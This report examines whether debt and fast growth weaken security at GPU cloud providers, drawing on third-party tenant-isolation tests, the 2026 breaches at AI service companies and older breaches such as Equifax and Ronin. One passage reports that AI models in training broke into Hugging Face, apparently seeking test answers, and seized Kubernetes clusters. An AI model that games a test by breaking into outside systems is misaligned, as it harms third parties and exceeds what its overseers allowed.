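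Nvidia now offers ready-made security profiles for InfiniBand networks, including one for bare-metal clouds and a stricter one that turns on the full set of management keys. Nvidia says a profile cuts setup from hours or days to minutes, and a companion tool scores the network's security and suggests fixes. The company admits that providers have underused InfiniBand's isolation features because the technology is less widely understood than Ethernet. Nvidia is promoting its own product, but if its estimate is even roughly right, skipping the keys at a new site now saves almost no time, and a provider that does so is more likely to be unfamiliar with the features than pressed by a deadline.

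Bare-metal customers also handle some of the security work. OpenAI's contract makes OpenAI responsible for securing the environment it runs on CoreWeave's machines, except where a failure by CoreWeave causes a breach. CoreWeave therefore has fewer programs to patch than a provider that manages everything for its customers. But CoreWeave must still update the underlying equipment. Some of these updates require restarts or power cuts, and a customer cannot easily check whether CoreWeave has installed the updates.

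Fast growth might even help with patching. According to Nanos and colleagues, the best cloud companies install patches with the same system they use to set up new clusters. A provider that hands over racks every week should find faults in that system sooner than one that opens one site a year.

Older sites benefit only if someone applies the improved settings there too. A launch team that corrects its template for the next cluster may leave the previous cluster unchanged, especially if the change would interrupt a tenant. A provider's first sites, where the staff were still learning, might then have missing partitions and keys, and any site that has been running for a year might have outdated firmware. An audit of only the newest cluster would miss both problems.

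## What outside tests and recent breaches show about neoclouds

The most detailed outside look at neocloud security is a round of tests SemiAnalysis ran from April to July 2026. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for flaws, looked more briefly at many companies that rent out single machines, and published their findings in August. That autumn, hackers broke into several companies that sell GPU time or run AI models for others. Those breaches are evidence of what attackers do with such flaws.

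### How the testers worked

Providers gave the testers tenant access to clusters. The testers compared the installed software with the oldest versions that had no known serious flaws. They then measured speed for a few hours and spent a few days simulating hardware failures. They also interviewed providers and customers about matters a tenant cannot see, such as how staff update firmware.

In earlier rounds, SemiAnalysis had mostly checked that software was up to date. This time the testers also tested what a dishonest tenant could reach. They used only publicly disclosed flaws, some disclosed more than three years earlier, and settings that any operator can check. Most of what they found therefore fits the narrow definition of security debt, because a competent provider could have known about the problems and fixed them.

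The testers reported every finding to the provider, explained how to fix it and set a 90-day deadline, which no provider missed. When a provider responded slowly or with hostility, the testers told its investors and its current and prospective customers. Few neoclouds normally face this much pressure, so the repair times in the study are probably shorter than usual.

### The flaws they found

| Failure | What a tenant could do | Providers affected |
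|---|---|---|
| Network partitions or keys missing or wrong | List other machines on the network, including other customers' | Two described |
| One powerful credential behind the monitoring dashboards | Read logs and measurements from every tenant | One described |
| Shared Kubernetes control plane, with software more than two years old | Run programs on another tenant's machines | One described |
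| Containers with an unpatched flaw | Take control of the machine underneath | "Multiple" |
| Data processing units in their default, trusting mode | Reach the unit that is supposed to confine the tenant | At least one, of a handful checked |
| Servers' management controllers open to tenants | See information about other tenants | No count |
| Storage that did not enforce permissions | See information about other tenants | No count |

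The exposed information belonged to banks, telecom companies, universities, AI labs and, in one case, the intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies.

That agency was a tenant of the provider with the monitoring problem. At first, the testers' dashboard showed another tenant's machine alongside their own four. The provider then separated the displays, but the credential behind the dashboard could still read every tenant's records. The testers could see how busy each customer's GPUs were, what its projects were called and how much storage it used. They could also see the customers of companies that resold the provider's GPUs. This information is less valuable than model weights, but an intelligence agency would presumably want to keep its project names secret.

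The first mistake there was a slip by whoever set up the testers' credential. The second was a design decision to rely on the display alone to keep tenants apart. Giving each tenant a separate credential would have taken longer to build, so haste may have contributed, but the provider did not say so.

The container failures were less serious than they might have been. At several providers, the testers broke out of a container and took control of the machine underneath, but it was a virtual machine, and they did not try to break out of that. Where a provider has two barriers, one missed patch does not immediately expose other customers, and staff have some time to apply it.

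The provider with the shared control plane had no such margin. It had put tenants on shared machines, against the guidance for the open-source program it was using, and had left a management service on those machines open to the internet. The testers found three separate ways to reach another tenant. A launch deadline could explain the original design, but it poorly explains why software was still out of date more than two years later. It seems more likely that nobody went back to finish the work, which is the third link in the critics' chain, or that the provider did not know the work was needed.

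### Haste, slow repairs and a request from marketing

Only one provider blamed haste. In its rush to hand over the machines, it had left out a network key that would have stopped an unauthorized machine from changing the network's settings. The provider said the cluster had not completed commissioning. The testers could find 80 nodes on the network from their own four nodes. They also noted that the provider held a single key that gave full administrator rights on every machine in their cluster, and that the machines had no firewall running.

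This is direct evidence for the second link, because a provider in a hurry skipped a security step that the customer would not normally notice. But the provider was hurrying to meet a research firm's schedule. No take-or-pay income depended on the handover, and no lender was checking the date. A provider might skip more steps when it risks breaching a loan covenant, or it might be more careful with a paying customer than with a tester. The explanation is also convenient, because being in a hurry is less embarrassing than not knowing how to do the work. The cluster's other network errors saved no time, since the provider had to correct them before the performance tests could run.

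Repairs took up to a week at the provider that had exposed the intelligence agency and months at the one with the shared control plane. In November 2025 the testers found that a third provider's network keys were wrong, and the provider said its engineers had corrected them by the end of that year. The three repairs differed in difficulty, and the testers do not report the providers' debts or growth rates.

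In April 2026, after SemiAnalysis had published the finding, the marketing team of the provider with the faulty keys asked the researchers twice to remove or reword the sentence about the endpoints they had been able to see, because it could damage the brand. The researchers kept the sentence but corrected the month of the test. The complaint was reasonable if readers would think the flaw was still there. But deleting the sentence would also have hidden from buyers that the provider had once left its network open, and buyers have few other ways to learn this. The request suggests that published tests hurt providers that fail them, which gives owners a reason to spend on security regardless of their debt.

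### Limits of the tests

The August article, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, doesn't report how many of the 25 providers failed each check, despite the "most" in its title. The four network, monitoring and control-plane cases involve at most four providers, or 16% of the sample, and one case may date from the 2025 round. The container failures add an unknown number of providers, so the share with a serious isolation flaw could be a fifth or well over half.

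Nearly all the providers are also anonymous, so nobody outside SemiAnalysis can compare the results with the providers' debts or growth rates. Even with the names, a researcher who ranked only 25 companies by debt and by number of flaws could not distinguish a correlation weaker than about 0.4 from chance at the usual 5% threshold. Separating the effect of debt from that of growth would be even harder.

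The sample was also not random, because providers chose to take part. They knew that testers were coming, and some probably prepared, which would make their security look better than it usually is. Others handed over machines that were not ready for customers, which would make it look worse.

SemiAnalysis sells research about the same industry, and a rude title attracts subscribers. But its researchers also reported that, in most programs, they could not find the AI-driven surge in flaws they had expected, even though this weakened their story. By November 30, Nanos and colleagues were describing "the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity", so their view of the threat had shifted within three months. The clusters they had tested were built and configured before that shift.

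There is little evidence for comparing neoclouds with hyperscalers. Microsoft's Azure had an outdated Nvidia driver, as already noted, but it passed four other version checks, on three programs and the firmware of its network cards. A low-ranked provider failed all four. This small sample suggests that Azure missed a single update, while the other provider routinely falls behind. The researchers do not name any hyperscaler as having failed to isolate its tenants, but they leave most of the providers that failed unnamed.

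The August article also compares bug bounties, which many technology companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. This comparison is more relevant to the cause of neoclouds' security problems than the version checks are. Together was the only neocloud the researchers knew of that had a paid program. Microsoft and Google offer six-figure sums for the most serious flaws, although the researchers accuse Amazon and Oracle of being cheap. A bug bounty costs very little compared with a GPU cluster and doesn't delay launches, so if deadlines were the main problem, neoclouds should still be offering them. The lack of paid programs fits inexperience or low customer demand better. It could also reflect a shortage of staff, since somebody has to read the reports and many of them are worthless.

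### CoreWeave's top rating

SemiAnalysis also ranks providers in its ClusterMAX series, which has four medal tiers from Platinum down to Bronze. In the November 2025 edition, Nanos and colleagues rated 84 providers and gave medals to 37. CoreWeave was the only one in Platinum, as it had been in March. Nebius, Oracle, Azure, Crusoe and Fluidstack were in Gold. Google and Amazon, which have far less need to borrow for their GPUs, were in Silver.

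CoreWeave's first place is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the critics' claim, that heavy borrowing reliably makes a provider worse, but the rating measures much more than security. Security was one of ten categories, alongside such things as price, storage and availability, so a provider could presumably come first with unexceptional security if it did well in the other nine. The tiers compare providers with each other rather than with a fixed standard, and the researchers say that the highest tiers go to companies whose new features customers like. CoreWeave (2025) announced the rating as confirmation of its performance, reliability and scalability.

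An AI lab signs a large contract with a provider it trusts, and lenders then lend against that contract. A good provider therefore ends up with more debt than a bad one, even if debt does some harm to both. CoreWeave might be more secure than its rivals but less secure than it would have been with more time and smaller loans. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to follow one provider as its debt changed, or compare two that were equally good at the start.

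A newer rating would help, since CoreWeave's debt has continued to grow. The tests of April to July 2026 were for ClusterMAX 3.0, but the August article previewed that edition without ratings, and CoreWeave does not appear to have received a rating from it by early December. CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis's Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* advertises three Platinum ratings, the third probably from ClusterMAX 2.1, a smaller update for which SemiAnalysis did not plan to retest every provider. CoreWeave's published ratings therefore seem to predate the full security audits, which makes them weaker evidence than they first appear.

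### A large customer's opinion

Patrick Wendell is a co-founder of Databricks, which sells software for storing data and building AI with it. In November 2026, Wendell wrote on X about evaluating neoclouds for customers' workloads. Prior (2026) reports in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* that only one of the companies evaluated had good enough safeguards. Wendell wrote that some leading neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms or physical datacenter security practices".

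A customer of that size can ask about things that a tester with a tenant's account cannot check, particularly guards, locks and who may enter a building. Wendell's remarks therefore cover physical security, which the SemiAnalysis tests largely missed. They agree with those tests on the main point, although Databricks and SemiAnalysis may have talked to some of the same companies. But Wendell did not name the providers that fell short or say how many there were, and a post on X is weaker evidence than an audit.

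Prior thinks the exception is Nebius, because Nebius has told its shareholders that Databricks chose its cloud. If so, the one provider that passed was growing quickly and running late at a site for Microsoft, which would mean that speed and missed dates alone don't make a neocloud insecure. Wendell's wording also suggests that the cause is a lack of basic understanding rather than deadline pressure. A provider that doesn't understand isolation would probably make the same mistakes even with another six months to prepare.

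Wendell also complained that some AI providers promise not to keep customers' data and then introduce features that undermine that promise. A case that same month at OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to companies that run AI models, suggests how much this can matter. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers had been stealing prompts from three of those companies for months. OpenRouter dropped all three and stopped listing 125 endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests, as eligible for customers who require that providers keep no data.

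### The breaches of autumn 2026

Most of the companies in the best-documented breaches are not strictly neoclouds. Fireworks AI runs open AI models for more than 10,000 customers, partly on machines that other companies host. Brev is Nvidia's platform for developers who rent cloud GPUs. Lightning AI makes PyTorch Lightning, a popular package for training models, and also rents out GPUs. NEAR AI sells access to models and advertises its privacy. These companies are still a useful comparison because they use much of the same software as neoclouds, and a growing number of neoclouds also sell access to models.

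*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's notice. Nvidia's notice to customers appears in Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) and Lightning AI's advisory are first-hand accounts. The advisory appears in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

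| Incident | Way in | Duration | What the intruders reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning AI, April 30 | Valid credentials for publishing its software | Unknown | Potentially the computers of anyone who installed two tampered versions |
| Fireworks, discovered October 6 | Fireworks' internal credentials | Unknown | Account and billing details, and for some customers access keys, datasets and unfinished models |
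| Brev, October | Unknown | October 4 to 20 | Possibly the keys that Brev uses to log in to customers' machines |
| Fireworks, October 24 | An outside cloud provider that hosted development machines | An attack on the provider began the day before | Internal data, invoices, payment history and customers' datasets |
| Lightning AI, November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| NEAR AI, November 8 | A flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models | Unknown, but included November 8 | Details of about 100 users, 18 customers' AI agents and two customers' access keys |

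Credentials are at least as prominent in these incidents as the isolation failures that SemiAnalysis tested for. No company in the table reported that one tenant had attacked another. The closest case is the second Fireworks breach, in which the intruders reached a tenant through its cloud provider.

### Fireworks

Fireworks, founded in 2022, looks at first like a company whose growth outran its security. In October 2026 it had 304 employees and had raised $1.8 billion, according to Bordeaux's profile for Contrary Research. It had more than 30 customers per employee. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company was valued at $17.5 billion in July and that there were talks about new funding at $30 billion or more. A company growing that fast could easily lose track of who holds which credentials.

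Fireworks has not said that this happened, though. It attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money. It also connected its breaches to a wider run of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models to use or resell. Neither explanation shows why the group could reach the credentials. No deadline appears in the reports of either breach. Fireworks raised its money mainly by selling shares, so loans secured on GPUs are an unlikely cause.

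The breaches also affected Fireworks' customers. The first intruders got into Uber's account and took information about drivers, reportedly including details of their driver's licenses. State notices list at least 7,870 people, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. The second breach involved tens of thousands of files. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a maker of office software. Notion learned that its customers' data might be involved on November 6, 13 days after the intrusion. Uber and Notion both cut their connections with Fireworks, and that loss of business should give an owner reason to care about security.

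Greig does not name the outside cloud provider in the second breach, which limits what we can learn from it about neoclouds. If the provider was a neocloud that had skipped security work to open on time, the breach would support every step of the critics' argument, including the last. If it was a hyperscaler, the breach would show the same failure at a company with plenty of money and experience.

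### Brev, Lightning AI and NEAR AI

Nvidia replaced the Brev login keys and said it had found no evidence of misuse. It does not appear to have explained how the intruders got in. Nvidia is one of the most profitable companies in the world and does not need GPU-backed loans, and it sets strict security rules for the neoclouds it rents from. Intruders were still active for 16 days on a platform that held keys to customers' machines. Nanos and colleagues had criticized a neocloud for a similar arrangement, in which a single key gave access to every machine in a cluster.

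The April attack on Lightning AI affected its software, not its cloud. Someone published two tampered versions of a package in a family that developers download more than 11 million times a month. *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, by Safety, which sells software security tools, reports that the release records were consistent with someone using valid credentials and bypassing the usual release process. Safety could not tell whether the credentials came from a leaked token, a hijacked account or an infected computer. Neoclouds and their tenants could have installed the package during routine work, however well they had secured their own networks.

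Nanos and colleagues listed Lightning AI again in late November, among companies that hackers had breached in the preceding weeks. The company does not seem to have published a post-mortem, and nothing indicates that the breach was connected to the April attack.

NEAR AI published its report a day after the date it gives for the intrusion, and the report explains more than most. The intruders used the SGLang flaw to run programs on one server and reached other systems from there. Much of what they found was on systems that NEAR AI had already moved away from. The users' details were in a system behind a retired chat product, and the 18 agents were on an old deployment outside the company's protected environment. The two access keys were in logs.

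Engineers everywhere put off shutting down old systems and keeping keys out of logs, so NEAR AI is the clearest example of security debt among the six incidents. The company could not control when somebody found a flaw in SGLang, but the intruders would have found less if it had done more of this work earlier. NEAR AI names the software flaw as the cause and does not mention deadlines, growth or money.

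### More attacks or weaker defenses

A run of breaches can reflect more attackers as well as more carelessness by companies. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, describes hackers who collect access tokens for AI models and use AI tools to speed up their attacks. Greig reports that Google's incident responders described LLMjacking at banks, retailers and transportation companies. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Nanos and colleagues argue that neoclouds and companies that run models have become targets partly because of Anthropic's efforts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Presumably, people Anthropic shuts out look for access elsewhere.

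A provider can fall behind in these conditions without cutting its security spending. In the earlier invented example, a provider that stood to lose $50 million in a breach should spend about $1.24 million on security if the chance of an attack is 50%, and about $2.16 million if an attack is certain. When attacks become twice as likely, a provider that was spending the right amount has to spend roughly three-quarters more to keep up, and it will look negligent a year later if it leaves its budget unchanged.

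Attackers also find missing controls at companies other than neoclouds. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was training broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, apparently looking for the answers to a test. They gained control of several Kubernetes clusters. According to Nanos and colleagues, Hugging Face had no rule to reject programs that requested dangerous levels of access. The testers found comparable gaps in Kubernetes settings at neoclouds. The fourth step in the critics' argument is therefore easier to believe than it was a year ago, although Hugging Face is not a debt-financed GPU cloud provider.

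### The largest neoclouds

As of early December 2026, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN do not appear to have disclosed a comparable breach, and none is on the list of recent incidents that Nanos and colleagues compiled on November 30. The known victims were mostly startups funded by investors, plus Nvidia. If debt were the main cause of breaches, we would expect the heaviest borrowers to appear on the list first.

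Their absence is not very strong evidence, because there are so few of them. If each of the three had a 30% chance of a publicly known breach in a given year, the chance that none would have one is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The big neoclouds are also less convenient targets for people who steal access to models. They rent much of their capacity to a few large customers who run their own software, whereas Fireworks had thousands of accounts with keys worth stealing. An intruder at a large neocloud would more likely be after model weights, and might try to avoid detection.

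## Breaches at other technology firms that were blamed on growth

None of the largest neoclouds appears to have disclosed a serious breach, so most of the evidence on whether fast growth leads to breaches comes from other technology companies. Equifax, Sky Mavis and Zoom all had well-documented security failures that somebody blamed on growth. Growth is easy to blame because most technology companies are growing when something goes wrong. The explanation is convincing only if the weakness arose during the growth and a slower-growing company would probably have avoided it or fixed it in time.

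### Equifax's acquisitions and an expired certificate

Equifax collects consumers' financial records and sells credit reports to lenders. In 2017, hackers stole personal data on 148 million people, or 56% of American adults. A staff report by Republicans on the House Oversight Committee called the breach entirely preventable, according to the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). After 14 months of investigation and a review of more than 122,000 pages of documents, the staff concluded that Equifax's aggressive growth strategy had left it with a complex computer network that was especially hard to secure.

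Much of Equifax's growth came from buying other companies. CyberScoop reported the committee's finding that Equifax had acquired 18 companies and had not understood how they changed its security. Richard Smith, the chief executive behind the strategy, had run Equifax since 2005, so it averaged about one and a half acquisitions a year. By comparison, CoreWeave bought four companies in 2025.

In May 2017, hackers breached Equifax through a serious software flaw that the company had failed to patch. The flaw was in Apache Struts, a free program for building websites, and its developers had released a fix in March. Equifax told its staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on the site where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. The hackers got in through that site and found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to access dozens of other databases.

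Equifax had a device that should have detected the data leaving, but it could not read encrypted traffic because its security certificate had expired. Equifax took 19 months to renew the certificate. When staff renewed it at the end of July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately. By then the hackers had been inside the network for about 76 days.

The hackers got in through the dispute system, which Equifax had built itself in the 1970s, decades before Smith's acquisitions, so the acquisitions did not create that weakness. Growth better explains what happened next. A company that keeps adding systems can lose track of which ones run a particular program, and Equifax had no complete inventory to check. It had also accumulated far more data for the hackers to find.

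The expired certificates at Equifax suggest a cause other than acquisitions. The House Oversight Committee counted more than 300, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, too many to blame on one employee. It also found no clear lines of authority between the staff who wrote security policy and those who ran the systems. The security chief reported to the head of the legal department, not to the head of IT. A company that had never acquired a competitor could have the same organizational problems.

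Equifax said the committee's report contained "significant inaccuracies". House Science Committee Democrats (2018) complained that it left out their proposals for preventing future breaches and repeated what journalists and government auditors had already found. They objected mainly to the missing proposals, so their complaint does little to weaken the findings about growth.

Growth probably made the Equifax breach larger, but poor management explains more of how it started and why it lasted so long. Equifax also grew slowly compared with neoclouds. It had twelve years to integrate the companies it bought, and a certificate's expiry date is known from the day it is issued.

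### A permission that outlived the emergency at Ronin

Sky Mavis makes *Axie Infinity*, an online game in which players collect digital creatures and trade them for cryptocurrency. The game runs on the company's own blockchain, Ronin, and a "bridge" lets players move money between Ronin and the much larger Ethereum network. In early 2022, a withdrawal through the bridge needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. Sky Mavis ran four of them, so an attacker who took over the whole company would still have needed one more signature.

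Sky Mavis' *Back to Building*, the company's post-mortem, explains where the thief got the fifth.

1. In November 2021, Ronin had more users than it could handle. Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, a community organization that ran another validator, to help it distribute free transactions. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf.
2. In December, Sky Mavis stopped using this arrangement, but nobody revoked the permission.
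3. In March 2022, attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee with a targeted message. They used that employee's access to reach the company's four validators.
4. They used the leftover permission to get the DAO's signature as well.
5. On March 23, they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, in two transactions.

The attackers stole about $625 million. Sky Mavis did not notice for six days, because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking organization backed by North Korea.

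Sky Mavis blamed its own haste, writing that it had made trade-offs "while racing for mainstream adoption", according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. The dates support this explanation, although companies may also like it because it makes carelessness sound like ambition. The Verge Today notes that the shortcut came months after the game had become hugely popular in the Philippines and elsewhere, where some people played it as a full-time job. With fewer players, Sky Mavis would not have needed the shortcut.

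Growth is a weaker explanation for why the permission was still there in March. Removing it after the arrangement ended would have taken minutes and disrupted nobody. This failure most closely matches the third step in the critics' argument about neoclouds, that nobody goes back to finish the work. Staff may have moved on to the next urgent problem, or nobody may have kept a list of temporary permissions. An expiry date would have solved the problem in either case, so Nvidia's rule that accepted risks must have one is sensible.

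The missing withdrawal alarm had even less to do with the November emergency. Sky Mavis could have afforded one, since it had raised about $150 million from investors in October 2021, the month before it took the shortcut. The company was short of attention, which rapid growth can cause even when a company has plenty of money.

The repairs took much longer than revoking a permission would have. Sky Mavis redesigned the bridge, hired outside security firms and offered rewards of up to $1 million for reports of flaws. It first expected to reopen the bridge by the end of April, then postponed the reopening to the second half of May, saying that it could not rush the work. It also planned to have 21 validators within three months. If a simple majority still had to sign, a thief who controlled Sky Mavis's four validators would then need seven more signatures instead of one.

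Sky Mavis raised $150 million in a round led by Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, to help reimburse its users for the theft. It had raised about the same amount six months earlier to fund its growth.

### Zoom's surge and its older problems

Zoom, the video-call company, grew faster than any neocloud. As the pandemic kept people at home, its daily meeting participants rose about thirtyfold in four months, from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. Someone who joined three meetings in a day was counted three times. By comparison, CoreWeave's electric power took a year to grow fivefold.

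Zoom had a series of security failures rather than a single breach. Strangers intruded on classes and meetings, a practice known as Zoombombing. Reporters and researchers found flaws in the software and misleading statements about it. On April 1, 2020, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, stopped all work on new features for 90 days and moved the engineers to security and privacy. Yuan said Zoom had designed its product for large organizations with their own IT departments and not foreseen that the whole world would be using it within weeks.

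The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, also investigated. Its main allegations concern events from well before the pandemic. The FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) dates the start of the misleading claims about encryption to June 2016 or earlier.

| Problem | When it dates from | Whether the 2020 surge could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
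| Zoom promised end-to-end encryption, which only the people in a meeting can unlock, but kept keys of its own | June 2016 or earlier | No |
| An update secretly installed software on Macs that bypassed a warning in Apple's browser | July 2018; Apple removed the software in July 2019 | No |
| Some recordings sat unencrypted on Zoom's servers for up to 60 days, although Zoom had promised to encrypt them right after the meeting | Uncertain | Uncertain |
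| Zoombombing, which was not among the FTC's main allegations | Mostly spring 2020 | Partly |

Zoombombing fits Yuan's explanation. An IT department would have set passwords and trained the staff, but a primary school teacher working from home in March 2020 had to rely on Zoom's default settings. Growth changed the kind of customer Zoom had, as well as the number. A neocloud could have a similar problem if it starts by selling to AI labs, which employ their own security experts, and then sells to companies that don't.

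The surge helps explain why people found out about promises that Zoom had made four years earlier, but it cannot explain why Zoom made them. In March 2020, the news site The Intercept reported that Zoom could in theory access the contents of its customers' calls (Fortune, 2020). Far fewer people would have cared about this in 2017. A company that suddenly becomes famous attracts reporters, researchers and hackers, who find its old flaws along with any new ones, so growth can appear to have caused problems that it only exposed.

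Zoom was already growing fast before the pandemic, with revenue more than doubling in the year to January 2019. The hidden Mac software dates from that year. It saved users a click when they joined a meeting, which may have helped Zoom win customers, and it stayed on the computer even after the user deleted Zoom. Zoom built and released the software deliberately, so the flaw was not an accident caused by an overstretched team, and more time or staff would not have prevented it.

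The FTC did not say that hackers had exploited the flaws, and Zoom said it had already fixed them by the time it settled in November 2020. The settlement required a full security program, a security review of every software update and an independent assessment every two years. The FTC approved it three to two, and both dissenters wanted tougher terms.

Zoom's 90-day feature freeze was too short for its most important repair, real end-to-end encryption. The company began to offer it in October 2020, more than three months after the freeze ended. Zoom could pause new features because customers kept paying for the ones they already had, whereas a neocloud earns nothing from clusters it has not opened.

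### Weaker evidence from Twitter

On July 15, 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of politicians, business leaders and cryptocurrency firms and used them to advertise a fraud. Cooley's *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* describes the findings published that October by the New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates some of those firms. The hackers had simply telephoned Twitter employees and claimed to be from the IT department.

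Hinshaw's *NYS DFS Publishes its Investigative Report of the Twitter Hack* (2020) lists the weaknesses that the regulator identified: a lack of leadership, vulnerability to social engineering, and a failure to address the new risks of remote work. The list does not include growth. Twitter had no chief information security officer at the time, according to Moyo's *Twitter lambasted for lax security after ‘embarrassing’ hack* (2020). The vacancy is weak evidence that Twitter was growing too fast to recruit the staff it needed, because the company was 14 years old and this was only one job.

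The case for blaming growth comes from Peiter Zatko, whom Twitter hired as its head of security after the hack and fired in January 2022. In a complaint to US authorities that year, Zatko alleged that about half of the employees had access to sensitive live systems and that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing the number of daily users. Twitter called the complaint inaccurate.

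If Zatko was right about the bonuses, Twitter had the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which people neglect whatever their employer does not measure. But his allegations are about paying managers to pursue growth, which a company can do without growing fast. Nobody has shown that growth itself left Twitter open to the 2020 hack.

### Postponed work at Microsoft

Established, financially strong companies can also put off security work. Microsoft earned about $72 billion in the year to June 2023 and has the highest possible credit rating. That summer, it learned that hackers linked to China had been reading email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments.

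The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. They could use it to forge the digital passes that let people into their email. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's software let it work for company and government accounts too. Staff at the State Department discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reviewed the case in 2024. It found that Microsoft used to replace these consumer keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. Microsoft did not automate the process in time and had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old, so the seven-year-old key still worked in 2023.

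This is security debt in the narrow sense, because Microsoft knew it had to replace the keys and put the work off. The delay led to the breach two years later. The panel concluded that the breach was preventable and blamed an inadequate security culture. It suggested that Microsoft consider putting security ahead of new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements, much as Zoom had done in 2020.

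Growth may have played some part in this case. Microsoft as a whole was mature, but revenue at Azure, its cloud business, rose by about 50% in the year to June 2021. Still, engineers delayed because they had broken the service once while replacing a key and did not want to break it again. Neither growth nor a shortage of money was the immediate reason.

### Debt without growth at Rackspace

Rackspace, an older cloud and hosting company, has a lot of debt and little growth, the opposite of Zoom. The investment firm Apollo bought it in 2016 for $4.3 billion, largely with borrowed money. At the end of 2022, Rackspace owed roughly $3.3 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue. Its revenue fell by 7% in 2024 to $2.74 billion, and it lost $863 million, according to BriefGlance's *Rackspace Technology Inc*. Much of that loss was a write-down of past acquisitions and did not use up cash.

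In December 2022, a criminal group called Play attacked Rackspace's hosted Microsoft Exchange email service. iTnews' *Rackspace customer data taken in 'PLAY' ransomware attack* reported that the group accessed the mail files of 27 customers and that Rackspace decided not to rebuild the service. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the attackers used the month before. Rackspace had not installed it because of reports that it could stop people from logging in, and had relied instead on a temporary defense that Microsoft recommended.

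Rackspace said it waited for much the same reason that Microsoft kept its old key, which was that staff feared the repair would interrupt the service. Neoclouds have the same fear whenever a patch means taking GPUs away from a tenant who is training a model. This fear can arise without debt or a launch deadline, and a provider that stopped growing would still have it.

Rackspace had another breach in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Rackspace Spot Breach Let Hackers Read Customer Kubernetes Secrets*, reports that intruders used leaked credentials to enter Rackspace Spot, which runs Kubernetes clusters for customers. For nearly 22 hours on November 17, they could read customers' stored passwords and keys and start their own programs. Rackspace learned of the breach from a customer the next day. The company plans to close Spot on December 8, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Rackspace Spot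 Shutdown*.

Debt may have contributed. Rackspace was paying about $200 million a year in interest in 2022, enough to employ 500 security engineers at $400,000 each. After both breaches, it closed the email service instead of investing in it, which is consistent with debt overhang, where owners turn down repairs that mostly benefit lenders. But the service brought in only about 1% of revenue, and a debt-free company might also have closed a small, aging product after an attack.

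Neither Rackspace nor the reporters who covered these breaches blamed the company's finances. No public body has investigated Rackspace as thoroughly as the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated Microsoft, so it is hard to know whether managers ever refused a request for security staff because of the debt. The Rackspace case shows that an indebted cloud company can have repeated breaches without growing fast, but it does not show that the debt caused them.

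### Breaches that began with a supplier

Vercel hosts websites, and Mercor recruits experts who help train AI models. Both grew very fast, and in late 2025 investors valued each at about $10 billion. Both had breaches in 2026, but that alone doesn't show that fast growth had weakened their security.

In both cases, however, the breach began at a supplier, so a slow-growing company that used the same supplier in the same way might also have been breached. Growth could still have contributed if Vercel or Mercor added suppliers faster than anyone could check them, or gave them more access than they needed, but nobody has established this.

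Attacks on suppliers could provide better evidence about how growth affects security than most breaches do. A compromised supplier may expose hundreds of customers on the same day, through the same weakness. If growth makes companies careless, the fast-growing customers should lose more data than the slow-growing ones, or take longer to replace their passwords. A researcher with the supplier's customer list could check this, and could include the customers that were unharmed.

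### The companies that had no breach

Case studies of breaches leave out fast-growing companies that had no breach. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 technology companies are growing fast, and that 10% of each group have a breach. That makes 20 breaches at fast-growing companies and 80 at the others. If investigators blame growth for 15 of the 20, someone who reads only those 15 reports could conclude that growth makes a breach more likely, although in this example it makes no difference. The reader would also need to know about the 180 fast-growing companies that had no breach.

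The case studies omit services like Google Meet, which grew about thirtyfold in the first months of 2020, as Zoom did, but had no comparable run of security failures. The FTC brought no case over Meet's encryption. Google already had a large security team and long experience running services for the public. Fast growth may therefore do the most harm at companies that have not yet built up their security, which is more worrying for neoclouds than for hyperscalers.

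Veracode found long-unfixed flaws at 82% of organizations, so finding a neglected control after a breach also proves less than it seems to. If we picked four organizations at random, whether or not hackers had attacked them, there would be a 45% chance that all four had such flaws (0.82⁴).

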